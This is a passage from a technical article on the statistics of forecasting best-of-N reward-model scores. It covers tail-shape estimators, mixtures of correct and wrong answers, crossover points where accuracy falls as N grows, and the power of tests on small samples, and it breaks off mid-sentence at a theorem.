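The right-hand end of the plot is its least reliable part. The last possible threshold in the invented data is 19.4, with a single score above it, and the mean excess there jumps to 2.5. Belzile and Davison review an automated version of the plot that fits a weighted line to the points. It leaves out the ten highest scores as thresholds, because near-ties among them could give some points too much weight. With twenty tail scores, that would discard half the plot. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) instead adds confidence bounds, which make it harder to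 mistake the noisy right-hand end for a heavy tail.

The plot also requires a finite mean. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) shows that for power laws with an infinite mean, the plot approaches a random curve as the sample grows. This problem is rare with reward scores, since the Gaussian-tail assumption already requires a finite variance, but it can arise after exponentiating the scores.

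### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme-value theory provides a family that includes bounded, exponential and power-law tails. Under broad conditions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(S − u > x | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β is the scale, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. When ξ is positive the tail is a power law, and when ξ is negative no score can exceed u − β/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−x/β). Ghosh and Resnick give the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, which is the basis for this approximation. They also note that the generalized Pareto is the only family whose mean excess is exactly linear in the threshold, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ).

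The shape ξ also determines how much the score must rise for exceeding it to become ten times rarer. Each successive rise is 10^ξ times the previous one, so the rises are equal when ξ = 0 and grow by a factor of 1.78 when ξ = 0.25. For a normal tail the rises shrink, as they do when ξ is negative, but no single ξ reproduces them because the ratio between successive rises moves towards 1 further into the tail.

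In the limit of very high thresholds, a normal tail has ξ = 0, the same as an exponential. But it approaches that limit so slowly that, as Belzile and Davison put it, the shape is negative for all practical purposes. They attribute this observation to Fisher and Tippett in 1928. The local shape, which describes how the tail is curving at one threshold, is

z/λ(z) − 1

for a normal tail, where z is the threshold in standard units and λ(z) is the inverse Mills ratio from the fitting formulas. It is about −0.40 at the top 20 per cent, −0.27 at the top 10 per cent and −0.13 at the top 1 per cent.

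A fitted shape describes the whole tail above the threshold and is closer to zero. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto to ten million normal values above each of three thresholds:

| Share of a normal distribution above the threshold | Local shape | Fitted shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.270 | −0.123 |
| 5% | −0.203 | −0.117 |
| 1% | −0.127 | −0.088 |

The fitted shape is the one to use for extrapolation. With the local value at the top 10 per cent, the formula would cap the scores at 3.39, which one standard normal draw in 2,900 exceeds. With the fitted value, the cap is about 5.6, which only about one draw in 100 million exceeds.

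Testing whether the shape parameter ξ equals zero does not test whether a tail is Gaussian. Fitted to the top 10 per cent of scores, ξ should be about −0.12 if the tail is Gaussian and 0 if it is exponential. A log-normal tail, which is heavier than an exponential, also has a limiting ξ of zero, but Belzile and Davison obtained a fitted value of 0.26 from its top 10 per cent. Their fit came within about 1 per cent of the level exceeded by one value in 1,000, while setting ξ to its limit of zero gave a prediction 41 per cent too low.

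For the twenty invented scores, maximum likelihood gives ξ = −0.19 and β = 2.28.

| Tail fitted by maximum likelihood | Log-likelihood | V_1000 | V_10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal with the tail-mass condition | −32.74 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| Exponential | −32.99 | 25.0 | 29.4 |
| Generalized Pareto | −32.72 | 22.5 | 24.2 |

The generalized Pareto fit implies that no score can exceed 27.3, but this limit is far from certain. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of tail scores. Here it is 0.18, so an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.54 to 0.17. That range includes shapes for Gaussian, exponential and power-law tails. With the shape at the upper end, the forecast of V_10,000 would be about 42. The interval may still understate the uncertainty, since Belzile and Davison warn that maximum-likelihood estimates can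 have a large bias in small samples.

A fit can pass a goodness-of-fit test and still give an unreliable shape estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gave a language model 2,000 prompts, scored the toxicity of its replies and fitted the top 5 per cent, or 100 scores. Adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. All the fits passed an Anderson–Darling test. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the two shape estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

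For forecasting best-of-N scores, the generalized Pareto is most useful as a check on the Gaussian. It doesn't assume a particular kind of tail, but it has an extra shape parameter that a few dozen scores can't determine. If the shape estimated from a large sample is well above zero at several thresholds, the Gaussian forecast is probably too low.

### The Hill estimator depends on where zero is

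The Hill estimator is a popular measure of heavy tails. For k positive tail scores above a positive threshold u, it averages the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold:

H = (1/k) Σ ln(Sᵢ/u).

If the tail is a power law in the score itself, H estimates ξ, and the tail index, 1/H, estimates the exponent. A lower index means a heavier tail. The twenty invented scores give H = 0.115 and a tail index of 8.7.

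Adding a constant to every score changes the Hill estimate. Rácz and Kertész (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, point out that the estimator is unaffected by rescaling but makes systematic errors when the data are shifted. Zero has a fixed meaning for physical quantities such as rainfall, but not for the scores of a preference-trained reward model. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change which output best-of-N selects, yet it raises the estimated tail index of the invented data to about 61.

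Adding a constant to the scores also changes the forecast. To find the level that a share q of outputs exceeds, the usual extrapolation formula multiplies the threshold by (α/q)^H, where α is the share above the threshold. The forecasts in the table come from adding a constant to the invented scores, applying this formula, and subtracting the constant from the result.

| Constant added | Tail index | Level exceeded by 1 output in 10,000 |
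|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3.4 | 49.0 |
| 0 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 100 | 61 | 28.9 |

All three rows describe the same twenty outputs. As the constant grows, the forecast approaches the exponential forecast of 28.3 but never gets as low as the Gaussian forecast of 24.9.

Even with more data, the Hill estimator would indicate a power law of some strength for normal or bounded scores, because H is always positive. In theory, a plot of H against the number of tail scores levels off if the tail is a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses such plots alongside normal and exponential probability plots to examine reward models. But the curves are rough, and an analyst can often find a level stretch somewhere. In the Padua rainfall data, Belzile and Davison found that the Hill estimates were much higher than the generalized Pareto shape estimates, and that rainfall forecasts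 based on the Hill estimates kept rising as more observations were included.

Several estimators are unaffected by shifting the scores. The simplest is the generalized Pareto fit, which uses only the excesses over the threshold. Fraga Alves proposed a version of the Hill estimator in 2001 that is unaffected by both shifts and rescaling, and *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) extends it. Both properties are necessary for reward scores because their zero and unit are often arbitrary. The Meerschaert–Scheffler estimator, which Rácz and Kertész discuss, is unaffected by shifts but not by rescaling. Belzile and Davison describe another estimator with both properties, but it takes logarithms of the gaps between scores, so it is undefined when scores tie. Rounding to bfloat16 often causes such ties.

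### Scores with an upper limit

Mapping reward scores into the range from 0 to 1 can change the apparent tail. The toxicity scores in Zhou's study come from a classifier whose last step applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)) to an unbounded number ℓ. For four language models, with 30,000 replies each, the generalized Pareto shape parameter for the top 5 per cent of scores was between 0.9 and 1.2. That would be an extremely heavy tail, although no score can exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores back to ℓ and fitted the top 1 per cent, the shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test.

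The false heavy tails more likely come from the lower end of the sigmoid than from its upper limit. Most of the toxicity scores were close to zero, where the sigmoid of ℓ, the value before the sigmoid is applied, is almost the same as exp(ℓ), and exponentiating turns an exponential tail into a power law. Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the upper limit, but the limit alone cannot explain a positive shape. It does explain why one model's shape on the 0-to-1 scale was 1.21 for the top 5 per cent but −1.01 for the top 1 per cent, where many scores were close to 1. An analyst who can get ℓ should fit its tail instead. As with logarithms, the forecast is then for the highest ℓ.

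Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, take a different approach and apply the Hill estimator to the distance from the upper limit. They rescale the scores r to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the gap 1 − r satisfies

P(1 − r ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ)

for small g. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, the estimate from the top K is

κ = (1/K) Σ ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)].

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many scores are close to the maximum. Under this formula, 79 per cent of outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 10, but only one in ten billion does when κ = 0.1. This is almost the reverse of the usual meaning of a heavy tail. The generalized Pareto shape for this model is −κ, so the tails that Hsu and colleagues call heaviest are the shortest in extreme-value theory. A large κ also leaves the best score little room to rise, whereas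 the best score from a heavy-tailed unbounded distribution would rise further than a Gaussian forecast predicts.

*Best-of-Tails* is a method for selecting outputs, not for forecasting V_N. It aims to benefit from high scores without picking outputs that the reward model has overrated. It strongly favours the highest scores when a prompt's κ is small and spreads its choice more evenly when κ is large, choosing each output with a probability roughly proportional to its score plus a constant. Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 outputs per prompt. They report that best-of-N tended to lose true quality at large N, while their method avoided most of that loss.

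The estimate of κ has the same weaknesses as the ordinary Hill estimator. Hsu and colleagues set K to about √N, so 50 outputs give only seven tail scores and a standard error of about 38 per cent of the estimate. They warn that κ is noisy below 50 outputs and that several peaks in the score distribution can distort it. It also depends on the assumed upper limit. For the twenty invented scores, κ would be 0.24 with a limit of 25 and 0.06 with a limit of 50. The method compares each prompt's κ with the median across prompts, which cancels any change that multiplies every κ by the same factor. But moving the limit changes κ most for prompts whose scores are close to it, so some of the effect remains.

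*Whether or Where?* avoids the scale problem by using only the ranks of the scores, which stay the same under any increasing transformation, even one that alters κ or ξ. However, this method requires answers of known quality, unlike the one in *Best-of-Tails*, which uses only the scores.

### Heavy tails in the reward model's errors

A heavy score tail raises the forecast of V_N, but the outputs in that tail may not be better. *Whether or Where?* models the score as true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error. With Gaussian errors, the quality of the selected output keeps rising towards the best possible as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, quality levels off at a lower value. With power-law errors, quality eventually falls back to the average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors.

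The tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about these errors. Even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than random selection if their variance is largest for poor outputs, and a heavy tail can have no visible effect at the sample sizes people use. The study simulated errors from t distributions, which have power-law tails, with up to 512 outputs per prompt. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell as N increased in every setting. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

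## When the scores have several peaks

The outputs to one prompt are often of different kinds, and each kind can have its own range of scores. On a mathematics problem, a reward model usually gives correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. On a sensitive request, refusals and full replies may form two groups, and so may two methods of solving a coding task. The score distribution is then a mixture. If each group is normal, its density is

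w₁φ(r; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂φ(r; μ₂, σ₂²) + …,

where each weight w is a group's share of the outputs and the weights add up to 1. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, assume two normal groups per prompt in their theory of best-of-N, because the scores they collected looked like that.

A histogram with one peak can still come from a mixture of groups. Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

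### When several peaks do no harm

Suppose 30 per cent of outputs are refusals with very low scores, and the scores of the other 70 per cent follow a normal curve. The top tenth then contains no refusals, so its scores follow a truncated normal distribution exactly. The tail-mass condition fails, because the density above the threshold is 0.7 times the normal density. But with unlimited data, Algorithm 1 applied to the top tenth would overestimate V_1000 by only 0.02 standard deviations and V_10,000 by 0.05.

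Li and colleagues plotted the scores for nine more partly written answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In several plots the body of the distribution was skewed or had more than one peak, but a normal curve fitted to the top 20 per cent of scores followed the tail closely in all nine. A comparison by eye can miss small departures from the curve, though.

Several peaks cause trouble when the threshold falls between two groups, or when the top group is a small share of the outputs.

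### A small group that looks like a Gaussian tail

In an invented mixture, 95 per cent of scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the other 5 per cent from one with mean 5, both with standard deviation 1. The table gives the forecasts Algorithm 1 would make from different shares of the scores with unlimited data, and therefore no sampling noise.

| Share fitted | Part of the tail from the large group | V_1000 | V_10,000 |
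|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 50% | 9.52 | 11.99 |
| Top 5% | 2.4% | 8.08 | 9.67 |
| Top 2% | almost none | 7.34 | 8.36 |
| Top 1% | almost none | 7.27 | 8.18 |
| True value | | 7.25 | 8.04 |

The two groups each make up half of the top 10 per cent. Algorithm 1 treats the distance between them as spread within a single tail, so its σ is about 4 instead of 1 and its forecasts are far too high. This mistake is easy to see because a Q–Q plot of the top 10 per cent would have a large step in the middle.

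The top 2 per cent is more misleading. These scores lie above 5.25, and only about four in a million of them come from the large group. The tail is therefore almost exactly a truncated normal with μ = 5 and σ = 1, and a Q–Q plot with both parameters free would be straight. But that normal curve has 40 per cent of its probability above 5.25, while only 2 per cent of the outputs score that high.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the two percentages are equal. To match the mean and variance of the tail, it returns μ = 1.91 and σ = 1.67, and the excessive σ makes the forecast worse as N grows:

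| N | Algorithm 1, top 2% | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.34 | 7.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.36 | 8.04 |
| 100,000 | 9.25 | 8.68 |

As before, comparing the fitted curve's threshold with the observed one barely reveals the error, since the two differ by only 0.1.

In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the top 2 per cent would be twenty scores, and nothing about them would look wrong. A histogram of all 1,000 would show a second peak of about fifty scores. An analyst who looks only at the tail would miss this peak, which is the clearest evidence that the tail-mass condition fails.

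### Correcting for the group's weight

The forecast is easy to repair once the weight of the top group is known. Let c be that weight and G the distribution function of the group's normal curve. At high scores, one output beats r with probability c[1 − G(r)], so the probability that none of N outputs does is

[1 − c(1 − G(r))]^N ≈ G(r)^(cN).

Both sides are close to exp(−cN[1 − G(r)]) when 1 − G(r) is small. The best of N outputs therefore behaves like the best of cN draws from the group, which gives

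V_N ≈ μ + σE(cN).

In the example, c = 0.05, so the best score among 1,000 outputs is close to the best of fifty draws from the small group, which is on average 5 + E(50) = 7.25. The formula works only if almost every batch contains some members of the group. When cN is only 3, about 5 per cent of batches contain none.

Faria and Smith use the same effective count, the number of outputs multiplied by the group's weight, but put it into a large-sample formula for the location of the maximum. For the example with N = 1,000, their formula gives 7.10, which is lower than V_N because it approximates the most likely maximum rather than the average maximum. Computing E(cN) directly avoids this difference.

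When μ and σ come from a free maximum-likelihood fit, c is the share of the sample above the threshold divided by the fitted curve's probability above the threshold. In the example, c is 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. The correction from 1,000 to 822 draws in the earlier free fit used the same calculation. However, this estimate of c is very unstable with twenty tail scores. In the data set of 200 scores, removing the top score changed it from 0.82 to 0.19.

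If a gap separates the groups, it is better to use every score above the gap. The number of these scores divided by m gives c, and their ordinary mean and standard deviation give μ and σ, with no truncation formula. If someone can check the answers, the analyst can instead separate the outputs into correct and wrong ones, which works even if the groups overlap.

An error in c matters less than an error in σ. In the example, using c = 0.10 instead of 0.05 would raise V_1000 by 0.26 and V_10,000 by 0.20. Overestimating σ by 20 per cent would raise them by 0.45 and 0.61.

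### Groups that the sample missed

All of this assumes that the sample contains the top group. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the distribution has a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of being absent from a sample of 50 outputs, and a 13 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 200. A 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one member requires 299 outputs.

Suppose 99 per cent of scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the 1 per cent missing from the sample have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Even with a perfect fit to the large group, the forecast would be V_1000 = 3.24. The true value is about 6.5, because a batch of 1,000 contains around ten scores from the rare group.

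No test can detect a group that is missing from the sample. If all 50 outputs came from the large group, they have exactly the distribution they would have if the rare group did not exist, so a high p-value, a straight Q–Q plot and stable refits give no evidence about whether it exists. The dangerous groups have weights roughly between 1/N and 1/m, which makes them common enough to matter in the large batch of N outputs but rare enough to be missing from the small sample of m. For m = 50 and N = 1,000, that range is 0.1 to 2 per cent.

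*Whether or Where?* proves a related result for the true quality of the selected output. If quality is bounded and two reward models differ only on the highest-ranked fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-N quality differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible quality. That bound is small until N approaches 1/δ. A finite pool of outputs therefore can't rule out a decline at larger N, and *Whether or Where?* advises against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the pool's size. Forecasting V_N from m scores also involves extrapolating beyond the pool's size.

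A sample may also contain only one member of a rare group. In the data set of 200 scores, either the fitted normal curve or a second group making up about 0.5% of outputs can explain the gap below the top score of 21.9. If the top output uses a method that none of the others use, or exploits a weakness in the reward model, the analyst should sample more outputs before fitting anything.

### Why the wider group wins at large N

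A group of outputs can produce most of the highest scores without having a higher mean. Suppose 99 per cent of scores are standard normal and 1 per cent have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. At N = 10,000, the best output from the large group scores 3.85 on average, and the best of about 100 outputs from the small group scores 7.5. A sample of 200 would contain two members of the small group on average, and each would have a 50 per cent chance of an ordinary-looking score between −2 and 2.

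*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Taro Yano, Yoichi Ishibashi and Masafumi Oyamada, applies this idea to correct and wrong answers. If a share p of outputs is correct, a batch of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones.

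Let the correct scores be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the wrong ones normal with μ_w and σ_w. To a first approximation, each group's highest score grows like μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, but the term with σ keeps growing, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins. This gives four patterns:

| Higher mean | Larger spread | Typical accuracy as N grows |
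|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls |

In the second pattern, the two maxima are level when μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n). Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

V_N keeps rising through the crossover, since drawing more outputs can't lower the highest score. It rises faster once the highest score usually comes from the wider group. Someone who watches only the scores would see an improvement while accuracy falls. A Gaussian fit to a small sample could also mostly reflect the narrower correct group and underestimate V_N at large N.

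The formula for n* leaves out the share of correct answers, p, which can matter a great deal. With μ_c = 6.1, σ_c = 1.92, μ_w = 3.4 and σ_w = 2.85, n* is about 70. Replacing √(2 ln n) with the exact E(np) and E(n(1 − p)) puts the crossover near 60 if 30 per cent of answers are correct. If 10 per cent are correct, the wrong answers already have the higher expected maximum at N = 10. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best budget, although it agreed well with the peaks in their simulations.

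### Scores of correct and wrong answers

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score a public collection of model outputs, which has 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They report statistics for three sets of answers, giving 18 combinations of reward model and answer set. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16.

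These figures are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The last column applies the crossover formula to the rounded figures and is only illustrative, because each problem has its own two distributions.

| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Variance, correct | Variance, wrong | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
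| RM-RB2 | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 70 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | 25,000 |
| Skywork Llama-8B | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | 1 million |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | none |

The crossovers range from 4 outputs to a million. But for the Qwen3-1.7B reward model on MATH answers by Pythia-12B, an older and weaker language model, the variance is 9.6 for correct answers and 11 for wrong ones, and the same formula gives a crossover above 10^48. Yano and colleagues take the larger variance of wrong answers as possible evidence that best-of-N often goes wrong in practice. The variance alone can't show that, because the crossover may require far more outputs than anyone could sample.

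A second problem is that variance measures spread on both sides of the distribution. Five reward models in the table have a larger variance for wrong answers, but in four of them the wrong answers' scores have a longer lower tail than upper tail. The spread of the upper tail would be a better guide to which group has the highest scores.

### A stopping rule based on two normal curves

At deployment nobody knows which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups from the scores alone. Their rule works while outputs are still being generated:

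1. After t outputs, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
2. Treat the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the larger standard deviation, compute n* from the fitted values.
4. Stop once t is at least 32 and n* is at most t. Return the highest-scoring output so far.

The minimum is 32 because the approximation for the maximum is poor in small batches. At n = 32, its average error is still 3 to 4 per cent.

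The table shows accuracy on the problems where more sampling does harm.

| Reward model | N = 32 | N = 8,192 | N = 8,192 with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| RM-RB2 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule recovers 29 to 44 per cent of the accuracy lost after N = 32, but it often stops too late or not at all. Across all problems, it changes accuracy at N = 8,192 by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points and saves 21 to 32 per cent of the sampling compute. At intermediate budgets, it lowers accuracy by up to 0.4 points. Its main benefit is therefore the saved compute. At equal numbers of outputs, from about 128 upwards, the rule also beat five variants of an earlier stopping rule. At 1,024 outputs, its accuracy was 33.9 per cent, and the best variant reached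 32.2.

Step 2 fails when incorrect answers have the higher mean, which happened in 11 per cent of cases. This mislabelling usually does no harm, because the rule then tends not to stop. It is harmful when the correct answers also have the larger spread, which happened in 1.4 per cent of cases, because stopping would prevent a later recovery. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduces these harmful cases to 0.4 per cent, but it also lowers the share of cases where the rule could help from 71 to 57 per cent. A one-point margin is also hard to transfer between reward models. In the table of MATH scores, it is larger than the difference between the means for RM-RB2 but only a seventh of the difference for Skywork Llama-8B.

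Yano and colleagues limit their claims to problems with checkable answers, and say that the rule needs further study when the scores lack two clear peaks or are far from normal. Left-skewed scores could make the rule stop early even when there are no separate groups, because a two-group fit to a single left-skewed distribution tends to produce a narrow upper group and a wide lower one, which is the condition in step 3. The crossover estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. For the Skywork Qwen3-1.7B figures, a 10 per cent error in σ_w − σ_c moves n* from about 70 to about 35 or 200, depending on its direction, and a mixture fitted to 32 scores can easily be off by more than 10 per cent.

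The results in *Whether or Where?* suggest that harm from the top of the score distribution is less common than the variances imply. The study tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring outputs were correct less often than the average output, and all six were on a programming task. With 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no reward model given the question and answer in the usual format had a statistically supported fall in accuracy. These results don't contradict those of Yano and colleagues, because average accuracy over prompts can keep rising while accuracy on some of them collapses. Yano and colleagues went up to thousands of outputs and singled out the problems where accuracy fell.

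The same study gives reason to be cautious about methods that use scores alone. It tested how well several measures predict where a limit on N improves accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The spread of the highest scores had a value of 0.36, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5. A measure based on whether the highest-scoring outputs were correct had a value of 0.98. If the answers can be checked, labelling a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs finds a harmful group more reliably than fitting a mixture to their scores.

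## How much a small sample can show

A small sample may fail to reject a Gaussian tail when the true tail is not Gaussian. Even if the tail is Gaussian, the sample may be too small to estimate V_N precisely.

### The power to reject a Gaussian tail

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false model. This probability depends on the true distribution, and the exponential is again the benchmark alternative.

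Suppose the top share α of scores is Gaussian, and someone fits an exponential with the same mean excess. On average, each tail score raises the log-likelihood of the true model above that of the exponential by

D = ½ − ½ ln(2π) − ½zλ − ln α + ln(λ − z),

where z and λ are the threshold and the inverse Mills ratio from the fitting formulas. For the top 10 per cent, D is 0.0113 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for the top 20 per cent it is 0.0184. So a typical score from the top tenth makes the Gaussian only about 1.1 per cent more likely relative to the exponential.

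When two models are this close, the log-likelihood difference over k tail scores averages about +Dk if one is true and −Dk if the other is, with a standard deviation of √(2Dk) in both cases. A test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the time and has 80 per cent power needs those two averages to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations apart, which gives k = 2.49²/(2D). That is about 270 scores from the top tenth, which requires scoring about 2,700 outputs, or about 170 from the top fifth, which requires about 840.

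The same approximation gives the power at other sample sizes:

| Outputs scored | Power, top 10% | Power, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 200 | 17% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

When a test uses the top tenth of 50 outputs, a Gaussian tail passes 95 per cent of the time and an exponential tail passes 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of the Gaussian from 50 to only about 51 per cent after a pass, so a pass is almost no evidence for a Gaussian tail. Getting hundreds of tail scores from one prompt would take thousands of outputs, which is a reason to pool evidence across prompts.

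These figures are for the best possible test between the two models. They allow for fitting the scale, but they assume that the analyst knows where the Gaussian part begins and that the tail-mass condition holds. Further unknowns increase the required sample size. If μ and σ are both free, no sample is large enough to reject the truncated normal in favour of an exponential, because del Castillo shows that the exponential is a limiting case of the truncated normals. The tail-mass condition makes the test possible by ruling out truncated normals that are nearly exponential.

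### Trying to reject the exponential instead

An analyst can also take an exponential tail as the null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it. Del Castillo and Puig (1999), in *The best test of exponentiality against singly truncated normal alternatives*, prove that the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful unbiased test for this purpose. The test uses only the ratio of the standard deviation of the excesses to their mean. This ratio is 1 for an exponential tail and 0.87 for the top tenth of a normal distribution, so a low enough value rejects the exponential.

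del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011), in *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails*, simulated how the ratio varies in exponential samples. Only 5 per cent of the samples had a ratio below these values:

| Tail scores | Ratio needed to reject an exponential |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.674 |
| 50 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.846 |
| 200 | 0.890 |

A typical Gaussian tail has a ratio of 0.87, which falls below the critical value only once there are between 100 and 200 tail scores. This agrees with the calculation from D, in which the power reaches one half at about 120. The twenty invented scores have a ratio of 0.861, far above the 0.674 below which the test would reject an exponential.

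Heavier tails are easier to detect. Del Castillo and colleagues rejected the exponential in 40 per cent of samples of 50 from a fourth-power tail. But a test based on a single ratio can miss some heavy tails. The absolute value of a t-distributed variable with four degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, yet its ratio is exactly 1, as for an exponential, and the test detected the tail in only 38 per cent of samples of 2,000. A statistic that combined the ratios above three thresholds detected it in 98 per cent.

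A debate about the sizes of American cities shows what happens when tests have little power. On a logarithmic scale, a log-normal distribution becomes normal and a power law becomes exponential, so the choice between them is the same as for reward scores. Eeckhout applied a Lilliefors test to the whole distribution and accepted the log-normal. Levy applied a chi-squared test to the largest 0.6 per cent of cities and rejected it. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, trace the disagreement to the tests used, which check for any departure from the log-normal instead of comparing it with the power law specifically. The confidence bands from Eeckhout's test were too wide in the upper tail to distinguish the two distributions.

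Malevergne and colleagues then ran del Castillo and Puig's test. It did not reject a power law for roughly the 1,000 largest cities, but clearly rejected it once they included many smaller ones. The failure to reject is informative with 1,000 observations, because the test would usually have detected a normal tail in the logarithms, but it would have shown very little with only the largest twenty cities. Corral, Udina and Arcaute (2019), in *Truncated lognormal distributions and scaling in the size of naturally defined population clusters*, applied the same ratio to 7.6 million inhabitants of Catalonia, grouped into clusters by where they live. The power-law tail had a limited range, while a log-normal described clusters from a few dozen people to more than a million.

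Tests that assume less about the tail need more data. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) distinguishes half of a normal distribution from a power law without fitting either, using about 51 million and 300 million draws in its demonstrations. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, also conclude that popular methods need particularly large samples to distinguish exponential from power-law tails.

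### The error in the forecast when the tail is Gaussian

Even if the Gaussian-tail assumption is exactly true, the forecast has a sampling error. This error comes mostly from estimating the tail standard deviation, because forecasting V_1000 from a fit to the top 10 per cent multiplies that estimate by 3.61.

A standard deviation estimated from k scores has a relative standard error of about √((κ − 1)/(4k)). Here κ is the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. The kurtosis is 3 for a full normal distribution and 5.3 for its top tenth, so the relative error is 0.71/√k for a full normal sample and 1.04/√k for a sample of the same size from the tail.

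The true tail standard deviation is 0.411σ. Error in estimating it from k tail scores adds 3.61 × 0.411σ × 1.04/√k, or 1.54σ/√k, to the forecast. With six tail scores this is 0.63σ, close to the 0.73σ gain expected from raising N from 100 to 1,000.

The full error is somewhat larger. The tail mean is uncertain too, and its error tends to have the same sign, because an unusually high top score raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Including this and the uncertainty in the threshold gives a standard error of about 1.86σ/√k for V_1000. For other values of N the multiplier changes:

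| Outputs scored | Tail scores | Standard error of V_100 | Of V_1000 | Of V_10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.51σ | 0.83σ | 1.11σ |
| 200 | 20 | 0.26σ | 0.41σ | 0.55σ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.11σ | 0.19σ | 0.25σ |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.05σ | 0.08σ | 0.11σ |

The formula is a large-sample approximation and is rough for five or six scores. Dividing by the number of tail scores when calculating the variance makes the estimated standard deviation too low on average, by about 5 per cent with twenty scores and roughly 15 to 20 per cent with six. Most forecasts from five or six scores are then too low, but a few, from samples that happen to include a very high score, are far too high.

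For the invented data, with σ = 4.01, the standard error of V_1000 is about 1.7 points. The forecast of 23.0 is only 1.1 points above the highest observed score, so the data can't show how much 800 more outputs would add.

Fitting the tail can still save a lot of sampling. The highest score among 1,000 outputs varies around V_1000 with a standard deviation of 0.35σ. If the tail is Gaussian, Algorithm 1 estimates V_1000 with the same precision from about 280 outputs.

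The predicted gain from more sampling is also less uncertain than the predicted score, and the gain is what matters when deciding how many outputs to sample. Going from 100 to 1,000 outputs adds 0.73σ whatever μ is, so error in μ doesn't affect the predicted gain. With six tail scores, the standard error of that gain is about 0.31σ, compared with 0.76σ for V_1000 itself, though 0.31σ is still more than 40 per cent of the gain.

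### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Li and colleagues prove a general bound on the forecast error. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any δ below ½ and any m of at least c₁ ln(1/δ), the error satisfies

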